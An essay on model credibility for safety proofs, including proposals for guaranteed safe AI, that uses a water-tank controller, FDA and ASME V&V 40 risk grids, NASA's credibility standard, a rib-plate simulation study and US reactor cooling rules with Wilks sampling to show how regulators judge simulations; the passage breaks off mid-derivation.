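# How credible a world model must be before proofs about it count as safety evidence

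## World models, proofs and the vocabulary of model credibility

A formal proof of safety shows mathematically that a system never reaches a forbidden state, given descriptions of the system and its surroundings. Engineers already write such proofs for some aircraft and industrial controllers, and a group of researchers has proposed extending them to AI systems under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. The description of the surroundings, called the *world model*, is a mathematical or computational account of how the environment responds to what the system does. The proof holds only relative to that model. Regulators of medical devices, drugs, reactors, spacecraft and automated vehicles face a related problem when manufacturers submit simulations as evidence, and they have developed rules for deciding how far to believe a simulation. They look for *credibility*, meaning trust, based on evidence,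 in a model's predictions for one stated use. No regulator has yet ruled on a world model behind a proof about an AI system, so we can only infer what the existing rules would require of one.

### A tank that overflows despite a proof

A water tank, the running example in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), illustrates the difficulty. The version here differs mainly in giving the supply pipe a fixed flow limit. The tank holds m = 100 litres. At least once every ε = 10 seconds, a digital controller reads the level x and opens or shuts the inlet valve. The designers believe that the pipe delivers at most F = 1 litre per second, so they program the controller to open the valve only if x is at most m − Fε = 90 litres, and otherwise to shut it.

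The proof goes by induction over control cycles. Suppose a cycle starts with no more than 100 litres in the tank. If the controller shuts the valve, no water enters and the level cannot rise. If it opens the valve, the level was at most 90 litres, and in the ten seconds or less before the next reading at most 10 litres flow in. Either way the level stays at or below 100 throughout, the next cycle starts in the same condition, and the argument repeats. In the logic that Mitsch and Platzer use for systems that mix computation with physics, the theorem has the form

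A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S

where A stands for the starting assumptions, ctrl for the controller's rule, plant for the physics of the water (the level changes at rate f, and f never exceeds F), the star for any number of repetitions, and S for the safety condition x ≤ m. The square brackets mean that S holds after every possible run.

If the real pipe delivers 1.5 litres per second and the controller opens the valve at a reading of 90 litres, the 100-litre tank will have received 105 litres ten seconds later. The proof is still valid, and a proof checker would accept it again, because it covers only pipes that deliver at most 1 litre per second. If the pipe's true limit is G, the overflow in one cycle can reach (G − F)ε, which is the full error in the modelled flow over that cycle. Had the designers assumed a limit of 2 litres per second, the controller would not open the valve above 80 litres,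 and the tank would be safe but have some unused capacity. An inaccurate model can therefore still support a true conclusion, provided that it errs on the cautious side.

Mitsch and Platzer give the general rule that the proved properties hold if the real system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off". Their own model of a water tank has similar idealisations. It assumes that the flow exactly matches what the controller sets, and it leaves out disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow.

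Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019) found something similar with real equipment in *HyPLC*. They combined equations for two tanks with the control program of a water-treatment testbed, whose trigger levels earlier engineers had found by experiment. With no limits on the flow rates, the theorem prover KeYmaera X found counterexamples in which a tank overflowed or ran too low between two readings. The researchers then rewrote the program to shut the inlet whenever the measured inflow exceeds the remaining room divided by the cycle time, and proved this version safe. The new program needs no guess about the pipe, but it does need a flow meter that reads correctly and, in their equations, an inflow that stays constant until the next reading.

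An obvious remedy is to watch the tank with a *run-time monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold. ModelPlex is a method for deriving such monitors. In the example, the monitor would compare each new reading with the level that the equations predict. If the valve first opens at 40 litres, the monitor detects the surplus in time for a fallback controller to keep the valve shut. If it first opens at 90 litres, the monitor raises the alarm only after the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a monitor that looks one cycle ahead and allows for some departure from the model, but somebody has to specify how large the departure can be. They write that safety guarantees are impossible without such a bound. Monitoring reduces how much one has to know about the pipe beforehand, but some knowledge is still necessary.

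### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, generalizes the same arrangement. It pairs the world model with a *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. For the tank, the specification is x ≤ m. A *verifier* then produces a *proof certificate*, a checkable object showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Where a full proof is not feasible, the verifier may instead supply an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The scheme applies however developers built the AI system, even if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

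Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the check, so people don't need to understand the system or even the proof. A regulator could therefore settle doubts about the logic easily, even if an AI system had written the whole proof. But no such program can check the claim that the pipe delivers 1 litre per second.

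One can prove some claims about a program without a world model. "Whenever the reading is above 90, the program shuts the valve" relates an input to an output, so it can be proved from the program text alone. "The tank never overflows" also depends on how the water behaves. As Garcia and colleagues observe, industrial control code contains no description of the plant, so analyzing the code alone can prove only the first kind of claim. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about AI: without a world model, one can prove relations between inputs and outputs, but not between inputs and outcomes such as harm. For example, one might prove that a chatbot never prints a phrase from a forbidden list, but proving that its advice injures nobody would require a description of how people act on the advice and what happens to them as a result.

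The model has to cover much more of the world for some tasks than for others. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues list only constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis agent, they list a model of the human body and of the environmental factors that bear on disease. They accept that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, but argue that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a real advantage, although someone still has to check the beliefs against the world. The designers of the tank could have found their mistake by reading one line of the model and measuring one pipe.

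### What counts as evidence about a model

Engineers who rely on simulation have a settled vocabulary for model credibility. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines credibility as trust in the predictive capability of a computational model (*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions*, 2023). A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) divides the work of establishing credibility into verification, validation (which includes uncertainty quantification) and applicability (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, *In silico trials*, 2021).

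*Verification* is the check that the software solves the model's equations correctly. Suppose an engineer simulates the tank, now with water also draining through a hole in the bottom. The engineer can compare the program's output with the exact textbook solution for a draining tank. With a simple numerical method, halving the time step should roughly halve the error, and if it does not, the code probably has a bug. Viceconti and colleagues call this code verification. The next step is calculation verification. The engineer has no exact solution to hand for the actual problem, so they refine the time step until the answer stops changing and estimate the remaining numerical error. The program could pass both checks even if the model described the wrong pipe.

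*Validation* compares a model's predictions with observations of the real system. Viceconti and colleagues ask for two results from this comparison, the size of the disagreement and the uncertainty in it. For example, the model may predict that the empty tank will hold at most 60 litres after the valve has been open for a minute, while the gauge shows 90. If the gauge is accurate to within 2 litres, measurement error can't explain the 30-litre gap, so the model's limit is wrong. NASA (2024), in its standard for models and simulations, defines validation in terms of the "degree" to which a model represents the real world from the perspective of its intended uses. Under that definition, nobody can validate a model once and for all. The tank model may be good enough for ordering next month's water but not for deciding when to shut the valve.

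It is also easy to validate the wrong thing. In *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, FDA scientists Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019) review models behind devices that adjust a patient's treatment automatically, and they separate validating the controller from validating the model. A month without an overflow is some evidence for the tank's controller, but it is poor evidence for the pipe limit if the valve never opened near 90 litres.

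*Uncertainty quantification* means finding the sources of uncertainty in a model, putting numbers on them and working out their effect on the result. If repeated fillings give flows between 1.3 and 1.6 litres per second, then between 13 and 16 litres can enter in one cycle, and the threshold should drop from 90 litres to 84, or lower if the gauge might read low. Viceconti and colleagues list the input values, the numerical solution and the modelling assumptions as sources. NASA also separates variation in the system (the mains pressure rises and falls) from lack of knowledge (nobody has measured it at night), because further study reduces only the second. In the usual procedure, as Parvinian and colleagues describe it, modellers assign probability distributions to the inputs. But the tank's proof needs a ceiling that the flow never exceeds, which a distribution with a long tail does not provide.

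*Applicability* is how relevant the validation evidence is to the conditions and quantities for which people will use the model. If the engineers measured the flow at midday, with the neighbours drawing on the same main, their figure may be too low for three in the morning. The quantity can also differ, since a gauge records the average level, whereas an overflow depends on the water's height at the rim. In medicine the gap between the evidence and the model's use is often greater. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone remodels around an artificial hip, which its developers may have validated with strain measurements on a synthetic bone in a laboratory.

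*Calibration* is the adjustment of a model's parameters until its output fits data, and people readily mistake it for validation. An engineer who sets F so that the model matches Monday's filling log needs another log, such as Tuesday's, to test the model, because calibration produced the match with Monday's. Parvinian and colleagues class calibration as part of building a model, not of assessing it, but remark that developers of physiological models regularly present a good fit as evidence of credibility. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) kept calibration and validation separate in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*. They considered the plant, the same testbed that Garcia and colleagues later used, too complicated to model by hand, so they had software learn probabilistic models from one long operating log and tested them on another.

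The FDA is slightly less strict about this boundary. Pathmanathan's (2024) presentation of the agency's guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, lists calibration results separately from validation results but still counts them as evidence that a model can reproduce real-world behaviour. It would be hard to give such evidence much weight for the tank, because a model with one adjustable number will fit almost any steady filling.

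### Two meanings of "verification"

To a simulation engineer, verification means checking that software solves the equations correctly, while to a logician, formal verification means proving that a system, as modelled, has some property. Mitsch and Platzer use the logician's sense when they say that formal verification guarantees that a model is safe and that the remaining task is to validate the model. A developer could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that a system "has passed verification" and leave the regulator believing that someone had tested simulation code against known solutions.

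The confusion is old. NASA warns that some of its definitions may have other meanings in other disciplines, and the trade magazine Machine Design describes inconsistent terminology across industry groups as a continual issue in writing standards. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) is a standard devoted entirely to harmonising the definitions. From here on, *verification* has only the engineers' meaning, and *formal proof* refers to the logicians' activity. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI keeps its name, although its task is formal proof.

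Formal methods researchers and simulation engineers mean nearly the same thing by "validation". Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, write that a safety proof reduces the correctness of a system to the question "did we build the right model?", while simulation engineers ask whether they have solved the correct equations. Formal proof and verification both concern what follows from the equations, and neither shows whether the equations describe the physical system.

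### The question for a regulator

A developer brings a regulator an AI system, a world model, a safety specification and a proof certificate that passes verification. The dispute is over what evidence about the world model the regulator should also require before giving the proof any weight.

Those who write standards for medical devices say that the evidence for a model should grow with the risk of the decision it informs. That risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model in its stated context of use and how bad a mistake would be. Others would accept a simulation once its predictions match measurements within a numerical tolerance agreed beforehand. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI would include uncertainty about the model in the theorem, so that a less certain model yields a weaker guarantee. Sceptics reply that nobody can validate a model of an open system, one subject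 to influences that no one can fully list. Safety engineers treat the proof as one part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

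## The view that credibility should rise with the risk of the decision

V&V 40, the main standard for medical device models, published by ASME in 2018, ties the amount of evidence a model needs to the decision it supports, instead of setting one amount for every model. A developer first works out how much harm could follow if the model's results led to a wrong decision, and then collects evidence in proportion. A simulation needs little support if it helps a designer choose between two prototypes, but a great deal if it is the only reason to believe that an implant will not break inside a patient.

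The FDA based its 2023 guidance for device makers on V&V 40, and has since drafted a similar scheme for AI models in drug decisions. NASA's scheme, which grew out of the investigation of the Columbia accident, is older than either. NASA (2026) says in a modelling handbook that V&V 40 adapted several concepts from NASA's scheme.

### From a question to a level of risk

The FDA's device guidance has nine steps, and the first three follow V&V 40 closely. In step one the developer states the *question of interest*, which is the question, decision or concern that the model will help to settle. Pathmanathan explains that it should be narrow and should be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The FDA's example is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads that its makers anticipate. For the water tank, a suitable question would be whether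 the level can pass 100 litres while the controller runs normally. If a regulator applied the same rule to AI, a developer would have to name a harm and the conditions in which it might occur, which is roughly what a safety specification does.

In step two the developer describes the *context of use*, which is the model's role and scope in answering the question. The description covers what the model represents, its main inputs and outputs, and whether other information, such as bench tests or clinical data, will also inform the answer. In one context of use for the tank model, the proof alone decides whether the tank goes into service. In another, the proof supplements a month of supervised filling, so the model needs less support.

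The third step is to assess *model risk*, the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision and so to harm. It has two components, the first of which is *model influence*, the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Influence may be low if a clinician sees a simulation result alongside other information, and it is high if the result alone determines the therapy. The second component, *decision consequence*, is how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong, from inconvenience for a patient to serious injury or death. Pathmanathan stresses that decision consequence does not depend on the model. The assessor assumes that somebody has answered the question wrongly, by whatever means, and considers what happens to the patient.

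The developer then places the two ratings on a grid, where risk rises with each. High influence and high consequence give high risk, and two medium ratings give medium risk. The ratings are independent, so adding a bench test lowers the model's influence but does not make a fracture any less dangerous.

FDA staff treat decision consequence as risk in the sense of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, so the probability of harm counts as well as its severity. The two ratings are separate, so the consequence has to come from somewhere other than the model. This seems to rule out using the world model's own low estimate of harm as a reason to check the model less, which could otherwise tempt an AI developer.

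A proof certificate would probably not count as other evidence either, because it holds only relative to the world model. If a developer submitted only a world model and a proof, the model's influence would therefore be at the top of the scale. No regulator has ruled this way, but the definition is hard to read any other way.

### Planning the evidence, then judging it

In step four the developer chooses what evidence to collect. The authors of V&V 40 had in mind well-controlled bench tests, planned in advance. These suit some models very well. A metal implant can heat up during a magnetic resonance scan, for instance, and engineers can measure the heating on a bench much more easily than in a patient. Other models have no convenient bench test, so the FDA widened the list to eight categories of evidence. Three of them are comparisons with real data, from the bench, from animals or individual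 patients, and from whole populations. The rest are:

- code verification
- calibration
- emergent behaviour, meaning that the model reproduces some real phenomenon that nobody built into it
- the scientific plausibility of the assumptions
- estimates of numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use

The list is unranked, and Pathmanathan recommends that every submission address software bugs, numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce real behaviour.

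Step five introduces *credibility factors*, the separate aspects of the evidence that a reviewer might care about. Each factor has a scale of levels called a gradation. One factor, for example, is the number of specimens in a bench test. Level (a) is one specimen, level (b) is several but too few for statistics, and level (c) is a statistically relevant number. A developer with a medium-risk model would normally aim for (b). The gradations in V&V 40 have two to four levels while the risk scale may have five, so the two don't match exactly. Pathmanathan says that a developer between two levels should by default take the higher, but may try to justify any level.

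A more complex model is not automatically more credible on any of the factors. Viceconti and colleagues point out that a more detailed model usually has more parameters, some of them poorly known, and that the extra detail can hide basic errors in the model's form. They recommend sufficient rigour for the intended use. This matters for guaranteed safe AI because a very detailed world model would look impressive but might be harder to check than a crude one that errs on the cautious side.

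The developer judges adequacy twice. In step six, before any testing, the developer explains why the planned evidence would be enough if it came out as expected. The FDA recommends sending it the whole plan at this point for comment. The developer carries out the plan in step seven and judges in step eight whether the actual results support the use. This judgment takes into account how close the prediction is to the safety limit. A 5% error hardly matters if the tank model predicts a peak of 60 litres, but it matters a great deal if the model predicts 98. If the developer could not meet some goals, they may still argue that the model is adequate. Step nine is a separate credibility report, which sets out the goals and the levels achieved.

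The guidance applies only to models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics or a known biological mechanism, and excludes stand-alone machine learning. Many newer models are hybrids, such as physical equations with a learned component. For these, Pathmanathan advises developers to separate the two parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the first-principles part and ask the agency about the rest. By that rule, the guidance would cover a world model made of equations but not a neural network trained to predict its surroundings.

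### Two drug decisions that turn on an AI model

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) fills part of the gap by covering AI models, including those that learn from data, that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and model risk from V&V 40, but acknowledged that ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models of devices. Four further steps cover planning, testing, reporting and a final judgement. The FDA issued the guidance as a draft for comment in January 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in mid-October, still describes it as a non-binding draft.

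Two invented cases show how the rating works. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after dosing. Data from those trials suggest that some people are at low risk. The company now wants an AI model to identify these people from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values so that they can go home after dosing. The question of interest is which participants can safely do without inpatient monitoring. Only the model will answer it, so the influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home may have the reaction where nobody can treat it. The model risk is therefore high.

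Drug B is an injection that comes in multi-dose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to inspect images of every vial and flag any that contain the wrong volume. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, for instance if a nurse cannot draw out the labelled dose, so the FDA again rates the consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a representative sample from each batch before release. The agency therefore rates the influence as low and the model risk as medium.

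The second rating depends on which kind of error one is worried about. Sampling will probably reveal a filling machine that underfills vials all day, but it is much less likely to reveal a single bad vial. If a batch of 10,000 vials contains one bad vial and the manufacturer measures 20, the sample has a 0.2% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, only the camera can catch it. The FDA's matrix uses one influence rating for both kinds of error. The difference could be important for an AI system, because ordinary testing would reduce a regulator's reliance on the world model for common failures, but hardly at all for the rare and severe ones that most concern proponents of formal proof.

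Both examples stop at the risk rating. The draft rates the Drug A model as high-risk but doesn't specify how accurate it would have to be, because, the FDA explains, the right evidence depends on details that a hypothetical case cannot capture. If the evidence falls short, the company may add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If none of these is enough, it has to revise or abandon the context of use. A run-time monitor on an AI system would presumably count as one of the controls.

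The International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common guidelines, uses much the same vocabulary for drug development models in general. Under the 2024 draft of its M15 guideline, sponsors state a question of interest and a context of use, then rate the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

### One model of a rib plate in two contexts of use

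Park and Lee (2026) carried a V&V 40 assessment through to numerical results in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*. Surgeons screw these titanium plates to broken ribs. Manufacturers test a plate by resting it on two rollers and pressing down with two more to bend it. Park and Lee simulated this test with a finite element model, which divides the plate into many small pieces and calculates how each one deforms.

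The researchers considered two uses of the model. In the first, a manufacturer wants to sell plates with 10 or 12 screw holes instead of 8, and uses the simulation as the only evidence that the change does not weaken the plate. In the second, the manufacturer wants to sell plates already curved to fit the chest, and uses the simulation to supplement physical tests. A failed plate could cause a minor injury or require another operation, so the researchers rated the consequence as medium in both cases. The model's influence was high in the first case and medium in the second, so the overall risks were medium-high and medium.

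Park and Lee then set goals for 23 credibility factors. They applied the stricter set of goals to both uses, because work that satisfies a higher level in V&V 40 also satisfies the lower ones. They varied only the permitted disagreement between simulation and measurement, which was 5% for the change in the number of holes and 10% for the curved plates.

In verification, the software came within 0.704% of an exact textbook solution, and refining the mesh changed the results by less than 1%. For validation, they bent five flat plates with 8 holes, discarded one that had slipped, and compared the other four with the model.

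| Quantity | Measured | Simulated | Error | Error divided by uncertainty band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bending stiffness (N/mm) | 57.65 | 58.90 | 2.19% | 0.69 |
| Yield force (N) | 111.01 | 114.15 | 2.84% | 0.87 |
| Structural stiffness (N·mm²) | 109,452 | 111,840 | 2.18% | 0.69 |
| Bending strength (N·mm) | 888.04 | 913.23 | 2.84% | 1.18 |
| Force at 10 mm displacement (N) | 143.28 | 136.49 | −4.74% | 2.25 |

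All five errors are below 5%. The last column applies a more demanding test. The researchers estimated how much the simulated result could vary because of uncertain inputs, and how much the measured result could vary because of the specimens and instruments. They combined the two as the square root of the sum of their squares and multiplied by 1.73 to get a 95% band. For the yield force, the two uncertainties are 1.44 and 1.54 newtons, which combine to 2.11 and give a band of 3.64. The actual error is 3.15, so uncertainty alone could account for it. If the ratio of error to band is above 1, uncertainty alone could not account for the error, and something in the model is probably wrong.

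Two of the five quantities fail this test. One fails because the plate has bent permanently by 10 mm, and the model represents the metal's behaviour at that stage too simply. The other, bending strength, fails even though in this set-up it is just the yield force multiplied by eight, and the yield force passes. Their ratios differ only because the estimated uncertainty did not grow by the same factor as the error. The pass or fail result for bending strength therefore reflects how the uncertainty was estimated more than how the plate behaves.

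For the first use, the model predicted that the extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%. For the second, Park and Lee tested ten curved plates, five in each orientation, and found errors of up to 7%, which is acceptable under the 10% limit but would not have been under the 5% limit. The same model, with the same settings, was therefore good enough to support physical tests of the curved plates but not to replace them. The graded approach is meant to make this distinction, which a single verdict on the model would have hidden.

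Park and Lee judged their simulation not quite credible enough to serve as the only evidence. Nobody had bent a plate with 10 or 12 holes, and they conclude that somebody would have to do so first.

### NASA's matrix and factor levels

NASA often has to rely on models because it cannot test the real system. According to the NASA handbook, commercial aviation can reduce its risks through many hours of flight testing, while a spacecraft is often one of a kind and may fly only once. *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current revision of NASA-STD-7009, divides each axis of the risk grid more finely, into five levels. The levels of influence run from negligible, where engineers have ample test data on the real system in its real environment, to controlling, where the model is the only information they have. The highest level of consequence, catastrophic, includes permanent disability,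 death and the total loss of hardware.

| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

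In a red cell, the model is a clear candidate for every requirement in the standard. In a yellow cell, the project's managers and a technical authority responsible for the standard decide together whether to apply it. In a green cell, there is no strong reason to apply it. If a catastrophe is possible, no cell is green, even for a model with negligible influence. A world model that was the only evidence that an AI system would not fail lethally would fall in the top right corner.

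NASA then grades the evidence on a scale from 0 to 4. The 2024 revision has two assessments. The first covers the model as its developers release it, and has five factors: data origin, verification, validation, technical review and management of the development process. The second covers a particular set of results, and its factors include the quality of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty and the robustness of the results.

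On the validation factor, for example, a model with insufficient evidence gets 0. Level 1 requires the concept behind the model to address the problem and agree with whatever reference information is available. Level 2 requires the key outputs to agree with data from a sufficiently similar system, and level 3 requires them to agree with data from the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires all the outputs to agree with data from the real system over its full range of operation in its real environment. A model must fully meet a level's requirements to receive that level. A developer seeking permission for the first use of a new kind of system could reach level 3 at best, because level 4 evidence can't exist before that use.

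*Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* (Tatka, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the older version of the standard, which scored a model on eight factors and took the lowest score as the overall score. NASA now warns against combining or comparing the factors, because they are largely independent. Excellent software testing can't make up for missing data about the real world, and by the same reasoning, neither could a proof certificate, however good the proof.

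Unlike the FDA's device guidance, NASA's standard covers some learned models. Engineers sometimes train a fast machine-learning model to imitate a slower simulation or a body of measurements. According to the NASA handbook, such a substitute is subject to the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model if a critical decision depends on it. It has the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it imitates, in addition to its own.

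### How much rests on judgement

Critics of these schemes object that the levels and thresholds are ultimately a matter of opinion. Tatka and colleagues, who want numerical credibility scores for models of living cells, complain that V&V 40 never specifies how good the evidence must be before a model counts as credible. It also has no scoring system for separating credible models from others. They found no scores in the FDA's approach to devices either. They prefer NASA's scale but think its scoring still has a significant subjective component.

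FDA staff largely accept that credibility assessments rely on judgement. At the webinar where Pathmanathan presented the guidance, his colleague Brent Craven said that the justification for an assessment is "somewhat subjective sometimes" and that even V&V 40 has no way to quantify the final credibility. The defence of the approach is that developers make these judgements early and put them in writing. A developer who follows the FDA's advice shows the agency the question, the risk rating, the goals and the reasons for them before running the tests, and then compares the results with the goals in the final report. The FDA encourages the same early discussion for AI models used in drug decisions. A NASA project may adapt the agency's standard, but it has to justify the changes and get the technical authority's approval.

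The rib-plate study shows why this defence matters and where it is weak. Park and Lee intended to choose at least the second level on every three-level ladder and at least the third on every four-level ladder, but they set three factors lower. For example, they tested under only one loading condition, so they set their goal for the number of conditions at the lowest level. They say openly that they moderated the goals in proportion to the available evidence. But the graded approach is meant to set goals according to risk, and any model can meet goals that are set according to the evidence available for it.

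Their choice of friction coefficient between the plate and the rollers is a subtler example. They tried six values and adopted 0.1 because they judged that it brought the simulation closest to the measured averages. They then reported the agreement with those same averages as validation. At 0.05 the simulated force at 10 mm would have been 9% too low, and at 0.2 the yield force would have been 7% too high, so either value would have exceeded the 5% limit. Part of the agreement therefore comes from calibration. The curved plates are a fairer test because the settings had already been chosen, and the errors there were larger.

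A careful reviewer could have caught both problems from the published paper, which counts in favour of the approach. Park and Lee were writing a case study, not applying for approval. In an application, a reviewer who saw the plan beforehand could have insisted on a second loading condition or on a friction measurement from a separate experiment. But the FDA recommends this early consultation without requiring it, and a developer who misses a goal may still argue afterwards that the model is adequate.

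Models sometimes fail to meet the thresholds. Sim, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of finite element analysis results*, assessed a model of the screws that anchor rods to the spine. They rated the risk as medium in both respects and aimed for errors below 10%. They tried five assumptions about the contact between the screw and the test block, from frictionless to fully bonded, and none met the target on every measure for every screw. The largest error was 21.5%. When they prioritised two of the four measures, friction coefficients between 0.1 and 0.2 agreed best with the experiments. Deciding which measures matter most is again a judgement, and a regulator would want to see it before the results.

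Reviewers of bone plates and spinal screws can draw on standard tests and long experience of how such devices fail, so they have some basis for saying that a 5% error in stiffness is harmless. A regulator reviewing a world model for a new AI system would have much less evidence for such a judgment. Agreeing on a credibility standard in advance would still prevent the developer from relaxing it later, but it would not help either side decide how strict the standard should be.

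The scales also have a highest level of severity. On the FDA's grid it is serious injury or death, and on NASA's it is permanent disability, death or the loss of a vehicle. An AI failure that killed thousands of people would fall in the same cell as one that killed a single patient, and the same top levels of evidence would apply. A regulator could add levels, but neither scheme has a rule for doing so.

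The existing schemes offer a precedent for a decision that rests entirely on a model. At the same webinar, a participant asked whether a manufacturer could get a device in the highest risk class approved on computational models alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team at the FDA, replied that it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because the model's influence and the decision's consequence would both be at or near their maximum. He thought a mixture of simulated and real clinical data would be easier. By the same reasoning, a developer with a proof about a high-stakes AI system would do better to bring test results as well.

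## The view that simulations should meet numerical tolerances

Park and Lee chose their own limits of 5% and 10% for the rib plate, and another team could have defended different ones. Reactor operators have less freedom because US law sets a maximum temperature for the metal around nuclear fuel in a simulated accident, and regulators have since specified the required probability of staying below it. There is less to dispute afterwards, because the calculated result is either under the limit or over it.

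### A temperature limit in federal law

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, called *cladding*, can overheat, react with steam and turn brittle. No one will break the largest pipe in a working power station to test the emergency cooling, so the licence depends on a simulation.

The governing rule, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from 1974. Its current text appears in eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, as *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, and sets three numerical limits. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2200 °F (about 1204 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen released by oxidation may not exceed 1% of what would form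 if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The rule also requires, without setting numbers, that the core keep a shape that coolant can still cool and that its temperature stay "acceptably low" in the long term.

In *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (2024), Rafael Mendizábal Sanz of the Spanish nuclear regulator describes an arrangement in which the regulator chooses the accidents, the quantities to calculate and the limits, while the operator chooses or writes the software and runs it. An AI regulator that copied this arrangement would write the safety specification and the scenarios, and the developer would supply the world model.

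Under the US rule, the "evaluation model" includes the software, the assumptions, the parameter values, the procedure for handling inputs and outputs, and any part of the analysis that engineers do outside the computer. Once the licence is in place, an operator who changes the model or finds an error in it must estimate the effect on the peak temperature and report it at least once a year. If the effect is greater than 50 °F (28 °C), the operator must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Small errors are added by absolute size, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F, even though the final temperature is unchanged.

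This last provision would suit a world model that its developer keeps revising. A proof certificate holds for the version of the model that the verifier used, so a regulator would want to know how much the model has changed since. Counting absolute changes would stop a developer from offsetting one mistake with another.

### From pessimistic models to best estimates

In 1974 engineers did not understand these accidents well enough to simulate them realistically, so the regulations required pessimistic assumptions. Appendix K, also in eCFR, lists them. For example, the operator must assume the stage of fuel use that gives the highest calculated cladding temperature and the core power distribution that gives the worst consequences.

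A pessimistic calculation resembles a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, but it is weaker. As Mendizábal Sanz explains, setting every input to its worst value often works, but in a strongly nonlinear model the worst inputs do not always produce the worst output. Suppose the water tank has a backup valve that shuts whenever the inflow exceeds 1.2 litres per second. A cautious engineer simulates an inflow of 1.5, sees the backup valve shut at once, and concludes that the tank is safe. At 1.1 litres per second the backup valve stays open, 11 litres enter a tank that already holds 90, and it overflows. Trying to prove the tank safe for every inflow from 0 to 1.5 would have revealed the overflow.

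Pessimistic assumptions also make it hard to tell how much safety margin a reactor really has. By 1983, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Item C-4 Statistical Methods ECCS Analysis*, NRC staff intended to let operators use statistics to justify relaxing any pessimistic assumptions that the regulations did not require. The Commission went further in 1988 and revised the rule. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, explains that operators could now use best-estimate methods, which try to predict what would really happen, provided that they quantified the uncertainty. Operators can still choose to use Appendix K.

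An operator who takes the realistic route has to compare the model with experimental data, identify the uncertainties in the method and its inputs, and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. The rule does not specify a figure. Mendizábal Sanz reports that the NRC accepted 95% in a 1989 guide that barely covers the further uncertainty from running a slow program only a limited number of times. NRC staff describe the guide's methods as acceptable only in a generic sense, so an operator still has to justify using them for a particular plant.

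### Why 59 runs are enough

In a typical best-estimate analysis, engineers give each important input a probability distribution, draw a value at random from each, run the program and record the peak temperature. Then they draw new values and run it again. The *95/95 criterion*, now the usual standard, is a condition on the results. If Y is the calculated temperature and L the limit, it requires

Pr_S { Pr_Y (Y < L) ≥ 0.95 } ≥ 0.95

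The inner probability is the share of possible inputs for which the temperature stays under the limit. The engineers cannot know that share exactly, because they have only a sample S of runs. The outer probability is their statistical confidence, which grows with the sample size.

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the method behind the usual sample size in 1941, for quality control in factories. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose that the reactor does not meet the standard, so that at least 5% of the possible inputs lead to a temperature at or over the limit. A single random run then has at most a 95% chance of coming out under the limit. If the runs are independent, the chance that N of them all come out under it is at most 0.95^N. The engineers want this chance of a false pass to be no more than 5%, so they need

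0.95^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

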